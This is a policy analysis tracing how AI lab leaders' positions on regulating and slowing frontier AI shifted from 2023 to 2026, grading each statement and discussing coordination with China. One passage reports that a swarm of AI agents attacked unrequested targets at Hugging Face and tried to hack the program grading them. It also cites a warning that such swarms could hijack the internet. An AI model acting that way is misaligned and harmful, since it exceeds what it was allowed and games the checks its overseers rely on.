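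Sam Altman took a very different position before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead, and he favoured a single, light set of federal rules. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state AI laws.

The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a licence that a government can refuse is a kind of prior approval, and Altman had proposed licensing in 2023. He had always wanted a threshold, so he could have argued that licensing should apply only to systems much stronger than those of 2025. Even so, he moved from proposing a strong regulator to warning against one.

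However, this was a retreat on regulation, and Altman's licensing proposal had never been a call for a slowdown. OpenAI kept its conditional position on slowing down, but in a weaker form. In 2023, Altman thought that slowing down would probably be important. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself.

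In March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of people, Davalos (2024) reported in *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly* that the company had signed another open letter. The signatories promised to develop AI responsibly, which they would have claimed to be doing already.

### Amodei's article of June 2025

In the spring of 2025, a Republican bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article on 5 June. He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year ban, and asked instead for a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and how they reduce serious risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

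The moratorium discussed in this article was on state AI laws, but someone who finds it by searching for "Amodei" and "moratorium" may misread it as a call to pause AI. Amodei's remark about speed is also easy to misquote. He meant that AI was moving too fast for Congress to bar states from regulating it for a decade, and he did not ask for AI to slow down.

In the article, Amodei called for rules that were in one respect milder than those he had proposed in his testimony. In 2023 he wanted models to pass tests before release, whereas in 2025 he wanted companies to disclose their tests and accepted that a federal standard could replace state laws. Altman also asked for less than before, and his position changed more than Amodei's.

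Amodei's position on slowing was also more developed by then. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that AI progress could not be stopped but could be steered. He suggested that if democracies had a clear lead over their rivals, they might "spend" part of it on learning to understand what happens inside AI models before building truly powerful ones. This is a conditional slowdown position, because spending a lead means letting rivals catch up a little. The essay came 17 months before he called for an immediate slowdown, so he had considered the idea before 2026.

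### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second major request, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The institute's website dates it to 22 September, a month before its launch, so dates on the site need checking against other sources.

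This statement is grade 4 because its ban would begin immediately, even though it lists conditions for lifting the ban. It went further than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, because the ban could last for decades. Altman and Zuckerberg had said publicly in 2025 that their companies were aiming for superintelligence, so they could not have signed without giving up a stated goal.

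None of the five leaders signed. Musk's absence is the most noticeable because he had signed the 2023 pause letter. At the launch of a new Grok model in July 2025, he had said he was somewhat reconciled to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

### Which positions changed

| Company | 2023 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis urges caution and signs the extinction statement | Hassabis says he would have kept AI in the lab for longer; Google asks Washington to override state laws on frontier AI | Warnings about the same; rules weaker |
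| OpenAI | Licensing (grade 2); slowing at critical junctures (grade 3) | Against prior approval; slowing an open question | Rules much weaker; slowdown somewhat weaker |
| Anthropic | Tests before release (grade 2); halting in a bad scenario (grade 3) | Compulsory disclosure; spending a lead on safety (grade 3) | Rules somewhat weaker; slowdown about the same, with a more specific condition |
| xAI | Musk signs the pause letter (grade 4) | No call to slow | Much weaker |
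| Meta | A raised hand for regulation | Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence will bring new safety concerns | Warnings slightly stronger |

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have liked to keep AI in the lab and do more scientific work with it first. He was expressing regret about the past, so the remark rates no higher than grade 1.

Growing revenue alone can't explain what the labs asked for over this period. OpenAI's run rate grew roughly tenfold, and its retreat on regulation is what a critic would expect from a company with more and more to lose. But Washington changed as well. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. A week later, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American politicians with a cheap and capable model. A lab leader who still wanted licensing then had much less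 chance of getting it. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than OpenAI's, but Amodei publicly fought a ban on state laws, even though the ban would have spared his company some regulation.

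## Calls to slow down in 2026

At the end of 2025, none of the five lab leaders was calling for an immediate slowdown in AI development. Between January and July 2026, some of them made conditional statements, and the press reported a few of these as calls for a pause.

### January: a wish for more time

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, Hassabis and Amodei discussed what would follow human-level AI. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace than he was predicting would be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he would also like more time, but he didn't think the companies could simply slow down, because America's adversaries were building the same technology and a deal with them would be hard to enforce. Both men took a conditional slowdown position (grade 3).

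The same month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple for anyone to prevent its use. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going and saw no way to persuade them to stop. But he thought democracies could deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build powerful AI a little more carefully. He had already published this idea of "spending" a lead in April 2025, so his grade had not changed.

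### June: a way to slow down, and tests for new models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that "it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Quartz (2026) relays some of the evidence, including that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and that the median respondent in a March survey of 130 employees guessed that they produced about four times as much with AI's help as without it.

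According to Quartz, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. It also said each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. This statement is grade 3 with a very demanding condition, since one strong lab that refused could release all the others from the commitment to stop.

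Journalists and campaigners described the paper in conflicting ways. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Scientific American shortened this to "the call for a pause". The campaign group ControlAI then published a rebuttal, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. Axios and ControlAI are both right, because a company can ask for the means to pause without asking anyone to use them. Scientific American's phrase, however, would mislead a reader trying to date Anthropic's first call to pause now.

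In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before anyone may fly in them. He wanted outside testers to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A lab could accept all of this and keep training at full speed, so this is a call for rules (grade 2).

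He added that AI might, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. Governments might then need more aggressive measures. But he cautioned against getting "ahead of ourselves", and he did not name slowing down as one of the measures.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic "ultimately" concluded that transparency was the right approach, and that the time had now come for binding rules. But in July 2023 he had asked the Senate to require testing and auditing of new models. He may have changed his mind after testifying, which would be consistent with "ultimately", but someone who read only the 2026 essay would date his request for mandatory testing about three years late.

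### July: the employees' letter

Hassabis proposed a standards body in July. He mostly called for rules, but part of the proposal covered coordinating a slowdown if the risks became severe. A few weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

The frontier lab employees' open letter is short, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, prints the whole text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that there was a real risk of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society "may need the option to buy time". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

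Developing tools does not slow anything, so the request is grade 2. The sentence about buying time is closer to grade 3, but "may need the option" is weaker than saying that slowing would be right under a named condition. Nolan (2026) correctly reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Mowshowitz thought the careful wording was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. He quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" and complained that it was still soft-pedalling.

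Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures. He also reproduces a breakdown from the evening of the 28th, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. These made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, although the staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, including 267 anonymous ones whose names outsiders can't check.

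Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis, Musk or Zuckerberg, and he noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Zhao's signature shows the view of a senior scientist at Meta but not necessarily the company's, since Zuckerberg took a different view in September.

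Some employees went further in the comments beside their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", which is a present call (grade 4). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when development would need to slow, but that there should be a plan for slowing it. Both signed the same text, so readers can't infer an employee's grade from the signature alone.

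OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said it believed "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI's statement is close to what Altman wrote in February 2023 about slowing down at critical junctures, and is just as vague.

Axios reports that Altman told journalists at the Capitol the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, and that he had discussed with the White House "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". On a podcast he said "we may have to pace" development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. Taken together, these remarks describe a possible future slowdown. "The need" could be read on its own as a call to slow down now, but he tied that need to future models and said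 "may" when he had room to explain himself.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Around 1 September, Anthropic was already repeating that frontier AI development needed broader pacing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so safety work could keep up.

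Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He cited both OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of this. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

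His plan had three steps, which he said the world need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid it.
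- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said they make a slowdown easier to verify, but only the agreement among companies limits progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that he wanted governments involved because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they make. He suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

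Amodei said pacing would mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". NDTV Profit adds that he favoured checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, and to use it for better operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models.

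### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman's reply is the clearest of the four. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also supported access for independent evaluators and said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, but he did not say how much slower. His reply is a call to slow down now, the first from Altman in this record.

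Musk replied, "Dario is right". Amodei had made a prediction, a request and a three-step plan, and Musk did not say which he meant. The natural reading is that he agreed with the request, so he gets a grade 4 by endorsement, but his reply contains no commitment that anyone could hold xAI to. In June, Scientific American had quoted one doubter who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down", and the reply doesn't refute that. It also wasn't Musk's first present call, since he had signed the pause letter in March 2023.

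Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's plan correct. He could think so and still object to its timing or terms, so his statement falls between grades 3 and 4. It would be safer to write that he "endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan" than that he "called for a slowdown".

Zuckerberg disagreed that the labs have to slow down together. He thought each lab should look after the safety of its own models, which would still allow a lab to delay a dangerous one. He had dismissed fears about AI as early as 2016, and by the end of November Meta was the only one of the five companies whose leader had neither made nor endorsed a call to slow down now.

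### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay turned the September plan into an outline for a law. When he published it, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe Amodei's five principles for regulation. The law he proposes would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

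Three of the principles call for rules. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Every frontier company would have to let in the kind of evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted. The testing principle goes further than his June proposal because it would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release.

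The fourth principle, the speed limit, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This puts the essay at grade 4. The wait would apply even if no one had found a fault in the model. An agency could extend it, and the company could still use the model for safety research in the meantime.

Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would let regulators stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A company whose safety work kept pace with its models' capabilities would never have to pause. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, but he proposed no figures for the thresholds.

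Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon instead of stopping. After the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

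Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. The 14-day waits that Anthropic promised to observe alone would then total 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits in the law that Amodei requested would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. Unless an agency extends the waits, these totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. Häggström's complaint is therefore strong against Anthropic's promise but much weaker against the law.

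Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In 2025 he had accepted that a federal standard could replace them. In 2026 he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

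OpenAI's essay came out a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed two principles for shared standards among labs. The first is a limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. This limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that labs should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

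The limit is the more radical idea. OpenAI wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A lab could therefore do all its safety work well and still have to stop at the limit, whereas Amodei's fifth principle would let it continue. But OpenAI did not claim that any model had reached the limit, and it called continuing to build smarter AI "imperative". The essay is grade 3, as is its last commitment, never to build superintelligence if that would mean surrendering humanity's control over its own future.

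Altman's own post that day had a similar scope. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints it in full. He wrote that monitoring and alignment would limit progress in the near term, and that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. He called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. His November statements, graded alone, would place him lower than his September ones.

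OpenAI wanted to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and a better model would score lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who had presented the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Diario TI also relays Constantin's criticism, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

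That day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for humans to keep control of AI. His statement is at most a call for rules. The table lists the year's main statements and their grades.

| Date | Speaker | Grade | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Hassabis, at Davos | 3 | Needs coordination |
| January | Amodei, essay | 3 | Democracies must first have a lead; only slight slowing |
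| 4 June | Anthropic, paper | 3 | Labs in several countries agree and can verify |
| June | Amodei, policy essay | 2 | Tests for four dangers |
| July | Hassabis, standards body | 2, partly 3 | Slowdown only if risks become severe |
| 28 July | Employees' letter | 2, leaning to 3 | Asks only for tools |
| Late July | OpenAI and Altman | 3 | AI accelerates too much, or models become more capable |
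| 12 September | Amodei, essay | 4 | Limits on progress depend on coordination |
| September | Altman | 4 | Amount of slowing not stated |
| September | Musk | 4, by endorsement | Scope not stated |
| September | Hassabis | Between 3 and 4 | Endorses the direction |
| September | Zuckerberg | None | Each lab responsible for its own models |
| 30 November | Amodei, essay | 2, 3 and 4 | Needs a law, apart from Anthropic's own steps |
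| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | 3 | Applies at future thresholds |
| 30 November | Hassabis | At most 2 | Humans keep control |

### Did Amodei change his position?

Someone who said they would support a slowdown under a certain condition, and who now calls for one, may have changed position or may believe the condition has been met. A reader can find out which by looking for the condition in a text from before the call, then checking whether the speaker now claims it has been met.

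Anthropic's oldest condition, from March 2023, was evidence that AI would be extremely hard to make safe. Amodei does not claim that such evidence has appeared, and in November 2026 he still believed that people could build AI safely.

The July letter fits better. Its signatories said that society might need to buy time if AI development outran people's ability to understand and control it. By September Amodei thought this was beginning to happen. He can therefore reasonably say, at least about whether slowing was *needed*, that events had met a condition he had already accepted.

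Amodei changed his position on whether slowing down was feasible. In January, he wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. In June, Anthropic's condition for a credible slowdown was that labs in several countries agree and verify one another's compliance. Nobody had achieved that by September, and Amodei instead proposed that companies in democracies limit their progress together, without necessarily waiting for a deal with China.

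His explanation in September doesn't cover this. His remark about the weak models of 2023 was about the value of extra time, but in January 2026 he had argued that substantial slowing was impossible to sustain. Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack strengthen the case for a slowdown, but neither makes a rival government more likely to join one.

Amodei's September plan resembles the exception he made in January, since he wanted to keep the American lead and use it to be more careful. He could therefore answer that he never proposed the "substantial" slowing he had ruled out. But in June he had written that powerful AI was likely if existing trends lasted "only a year or two longer". If he had roughly the same level of AI in mind in September, an extra year or two would about double the remaining time, so it would be hard to call the slowing slight.

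The dates are consistent with Amodei's account of what persuaded him. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and a week later he signed a letter that did not ask anyone to slow down yet. He may have been persuaded later by METR's investigation, which came out on 26 August, 17 days before his essay. His description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" links to that investigation. Signing the letter doesn't show that he opposed a slowdown in July, because people who already wanted one signed it too.

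In the statements quoted here, Altman does not claim that one of the critical junctures he wrote about in 2023 had arrived, although that would have been a simpler explanation in September. He said that he agreed with Amodei, and in November he and Brockman again described limits that would apply at future thresholds.

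## Statements on coordination between countries

Lab leaders often point to other countries, especially China, to explain why they can't slow down. Their proposals for governments to limit AI together go back to 2017. These proposals differ mainly in whether China would be a party to the agreement or a rival of the countries in it.

### A coalition of labs in 2017

Page Hedley made the earliest specific proposal in a presentation to OpenAI's executives. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that a coalition of labs might eventually coordinate with "an international body akin to NATO" to keep the technology safe. He told the magazine that Greg Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

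Anyone who has Hedley's PowerPoint slides can check what he proposed. But Brockman's reply comes from Hedley's memory, and Hedley has since campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Amodei hired Hedley, but that does not show that Amodei or OpenAI adopted the plan.

The comparison with NATO matters, although it isn't clear whether Hedley or the magazine chose it. NATO is an alliance that some countries formed to protect themselves from others, so a similar body for AI could easily leave out China. By contrast, nearly every country, including China, belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Lab leaders have since drawn on both models.

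### OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence"

Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. They wrote that the leading developers needed some coordination and described two ways to get it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or everyone could agree to limit growth in frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

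They didn't propose a rate or explain how to measure capability. OpenAI had the same difficulty in November 2026, when it wanted to define thresholds by perplexity.

The new organisation would be "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", with authority over any project whose capability or resources, such as computing power, exceeded a threshold. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, restrict their deployment, and set security requirements. The authors thought that tracking computing power and energy use would help. They suggested that companies start following such rules voluntarily and that individual countries then adopt them.

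The exemptions were broad. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide what an AI may say. OpenAI put the systems of 2023 well below the threshold, so it would not have had to change anything it was then selling.

The proposal for an agency is a call for rules (grade 2), because a lab could pass every inspection and continue development at full speed. The proposal for a yearly limit is a conditional slowdown position (grade 3) that depends on a collective agreement. The statement also says it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" superintelligence altogether, because that would require something like a global surveillance regime.

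The IAEA is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Most of its members have to accept inspections, but the United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states and open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same rules would have the least power in the two countries with the most advanced AI. The IAEA also doesn't limit how fast nuclear power grows, so the yearly limit would have needed a different precedent.

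The post doesn't name China, but Altman evidently wasn't thinking only of US allies. In June 2023 he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to AI safety.

Hassabis made similar comparisons. In a Guardian interview in October 2023, he suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. He said this might be followed by a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, for AI safety research, and perhaps an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI. In early 2025, he proposed a CERN for building AGI itself, a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a wider body in which many countries would help decide how to use AGI. A joint laboratory would slow development only if the companies handed over their most advanced work to it or stopped competing with it, and he did not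 ask for either.

### Staying ahead of China, 2024 and 2025

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, Altman emphasised an alliance of democracies more than he had before, describing a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. He wanted an American-led coalition with better security, more data centres, and rules on which countries could buy chips. He still wrote that global norms would require dialogue with China, but he now called an IAEA for AI just one possible model.

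Amodei set out a more detailed version that October in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology and led to the creation of the IAEA.

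When DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, Amodei said export controls were now "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a remark ChinaTalk quotes above an interview with him. He explained that three to five American companies could already make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too.

Both companies made this argument to the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on AI policy. OpenAI proposed sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, with China excluded. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, as well as agreements with countries that host large numbers of chips to prevent chips from being smuggled to China. These agreements would be between governments, but their purpose was to slow a rival country.

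Other companies also argued for a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran the day after President Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told Trump, "America Must Win the AI War." Wang joined Meta that summer to lead its work on superintelligence.

Altman did not contradict his earlier proposals, at least in 2024, because he still wanted to talk to China. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 left out the international agency, but that is not the same as withdrawing the proposal. Amodei had no earlier proposal for joint limits with China to contradict. His 2024 essay can't fairly be read as setting a condition for such limits, because under its plan China would stop competing and the democracies would not have to slow down in return.

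There was a practical conflict, however. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (an opinion article) summarises a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the model, the players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Four outcomes are possible:

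- both players pause;
- both race;
- both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat;
- the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

When the winner of a race stands to gain more, there are fewer situations in which it makes sense for both countries to agree to limits. The labs told Washington that the first country to build powerful AI might dominate the others, which gave it a reason to reject the joint limits that some of the labs had proposed. They may have believed this, and it may be true, but saying it made a deal harder to reach.

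### Four levels of agreement with China

Anthropic's statements in June 2026 still supported both approaches. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's policy essay backed chip export controls and coordination among democracies, and The Decoder called his reasoning "Cold War logic in AI clothing". A week later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) described the company as urging "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control". Arms control requires adversaries to take part, and Anthropic's 4 June paper made a slowdown depend on labs in more than one country.

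In September Amodei tried to combine the two. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the fullest account of what he wanted governments to negotiate with China. The New Indian Express lists four levels of agreement.

| Level | What the countries would agree to do | Grade | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI help with biological weapons | 2 | Outsiders can test public models but not secret ones |
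| 2 | Test powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | 2 | Each side must trust or repeat the other's tests |
| 3 | Keep to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | 3 | Nobody can see the speed from outside |
| 4 | Pause entirely | 3 | Either side could train a model in secret |

Amodei thought a full pause was unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify. He cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, as a precedent for the speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because governments could not reliably detect them. By that reasoning, the speed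 limit would have to wait until governments can measure the pace of AI development.

Until there is a deal with China, Amodei wants any slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He argued that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. If the lead were nine months, for example, American companies would need an agreement with China only to slow down by more than nine months.

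This makes his position less restrictive than some coverage suggested. The Indian Express reports that he said American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese labs are free to advance. In the passage Shultz quotes, he allows American companies to slow down unilaterally until they have used up their lead.

People disagree about how much time that gives them. The blog post *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and considers whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the later levels of agreement are essential.

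Amodei also wanted to widen America's lead over China. He asked the US government to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models cheaply by training on their outputs. According to The Indian Express, he argued that a bigger lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

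The New Indian Express doubts that export controls would make China want a deal. It says Amodei's plan fits the part of the Leuven model where the leader pauses and the player behind sprints. In the model, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. On this view, Amodei should have written more about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, which got one sentence, and less about chips, which got three paragraphs. But export controls could still give the American companies more time to be careful, even without a deal.

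In November Amodei kept both parts of the plan: coordination with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". Lifland points out that the essay says little about international coordination. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

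On the same day, Hassabis endorsed the call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen write that Burnham wanted to base the pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Hassabis looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Without inspections or limits of the kind Hassabis had discussed in 2023 and 2025, the principle would commit countries to very little, because nearly every government could sign such a pact and believe it was already complying.

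### Replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he stressed America's lead over China and said "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express adds that he called fear of AI a "hoax", and that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Both men assumed the winner would have an enormous advantage, as the labs had argued in 2024 and 2025.

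*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI technology. The ministry's remarks appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which also interviewed three researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while asking for restrictions to slow it down. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

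Some accounts have attributed the reply to the wrong person. The blogger Alberto wrote that Xi Jinping had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", but Stan attributes the criticism to the ministry and the Global Times. A ministry's remarks carry less weight than a president's and leave the president freer to take a different position in negotiations.

The two governments did agree later that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could give Beijing some of the evidence of danger that is described in the New Indian Express article as more useful than chip controls. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to use their September talks to work out how to define urgent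 safety concerns and share AI research. Neither government has accepted a limit on the pace of AI development.

### Testing "we would slow if others did"

As long as an international agreement looks unlikely, a lab that sincerely wants one and a lab that doesn't can behave the same way. Both say they would slow down if China did, and both keep building because China hasn't agreed. Since that condition isn't met, nobody can catch the insincere lab breaking its promise.

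A lab's promise to slow down if governments agree to a joint slowdown has a low expected cost when agreement is unlikely. Suppose the slowdown would cost the lab $20 billion, and its leaders think there is a 2% chance that governments will agree. The promise then has an expected cost of $400 million. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost becomes $10 billion. A lab that never meant to keep its promise would have good reason to add new conditions as a deal became more likely, so its statements just before serious talks are better evidence of its intentions than those it makes when nobody is negotiating.

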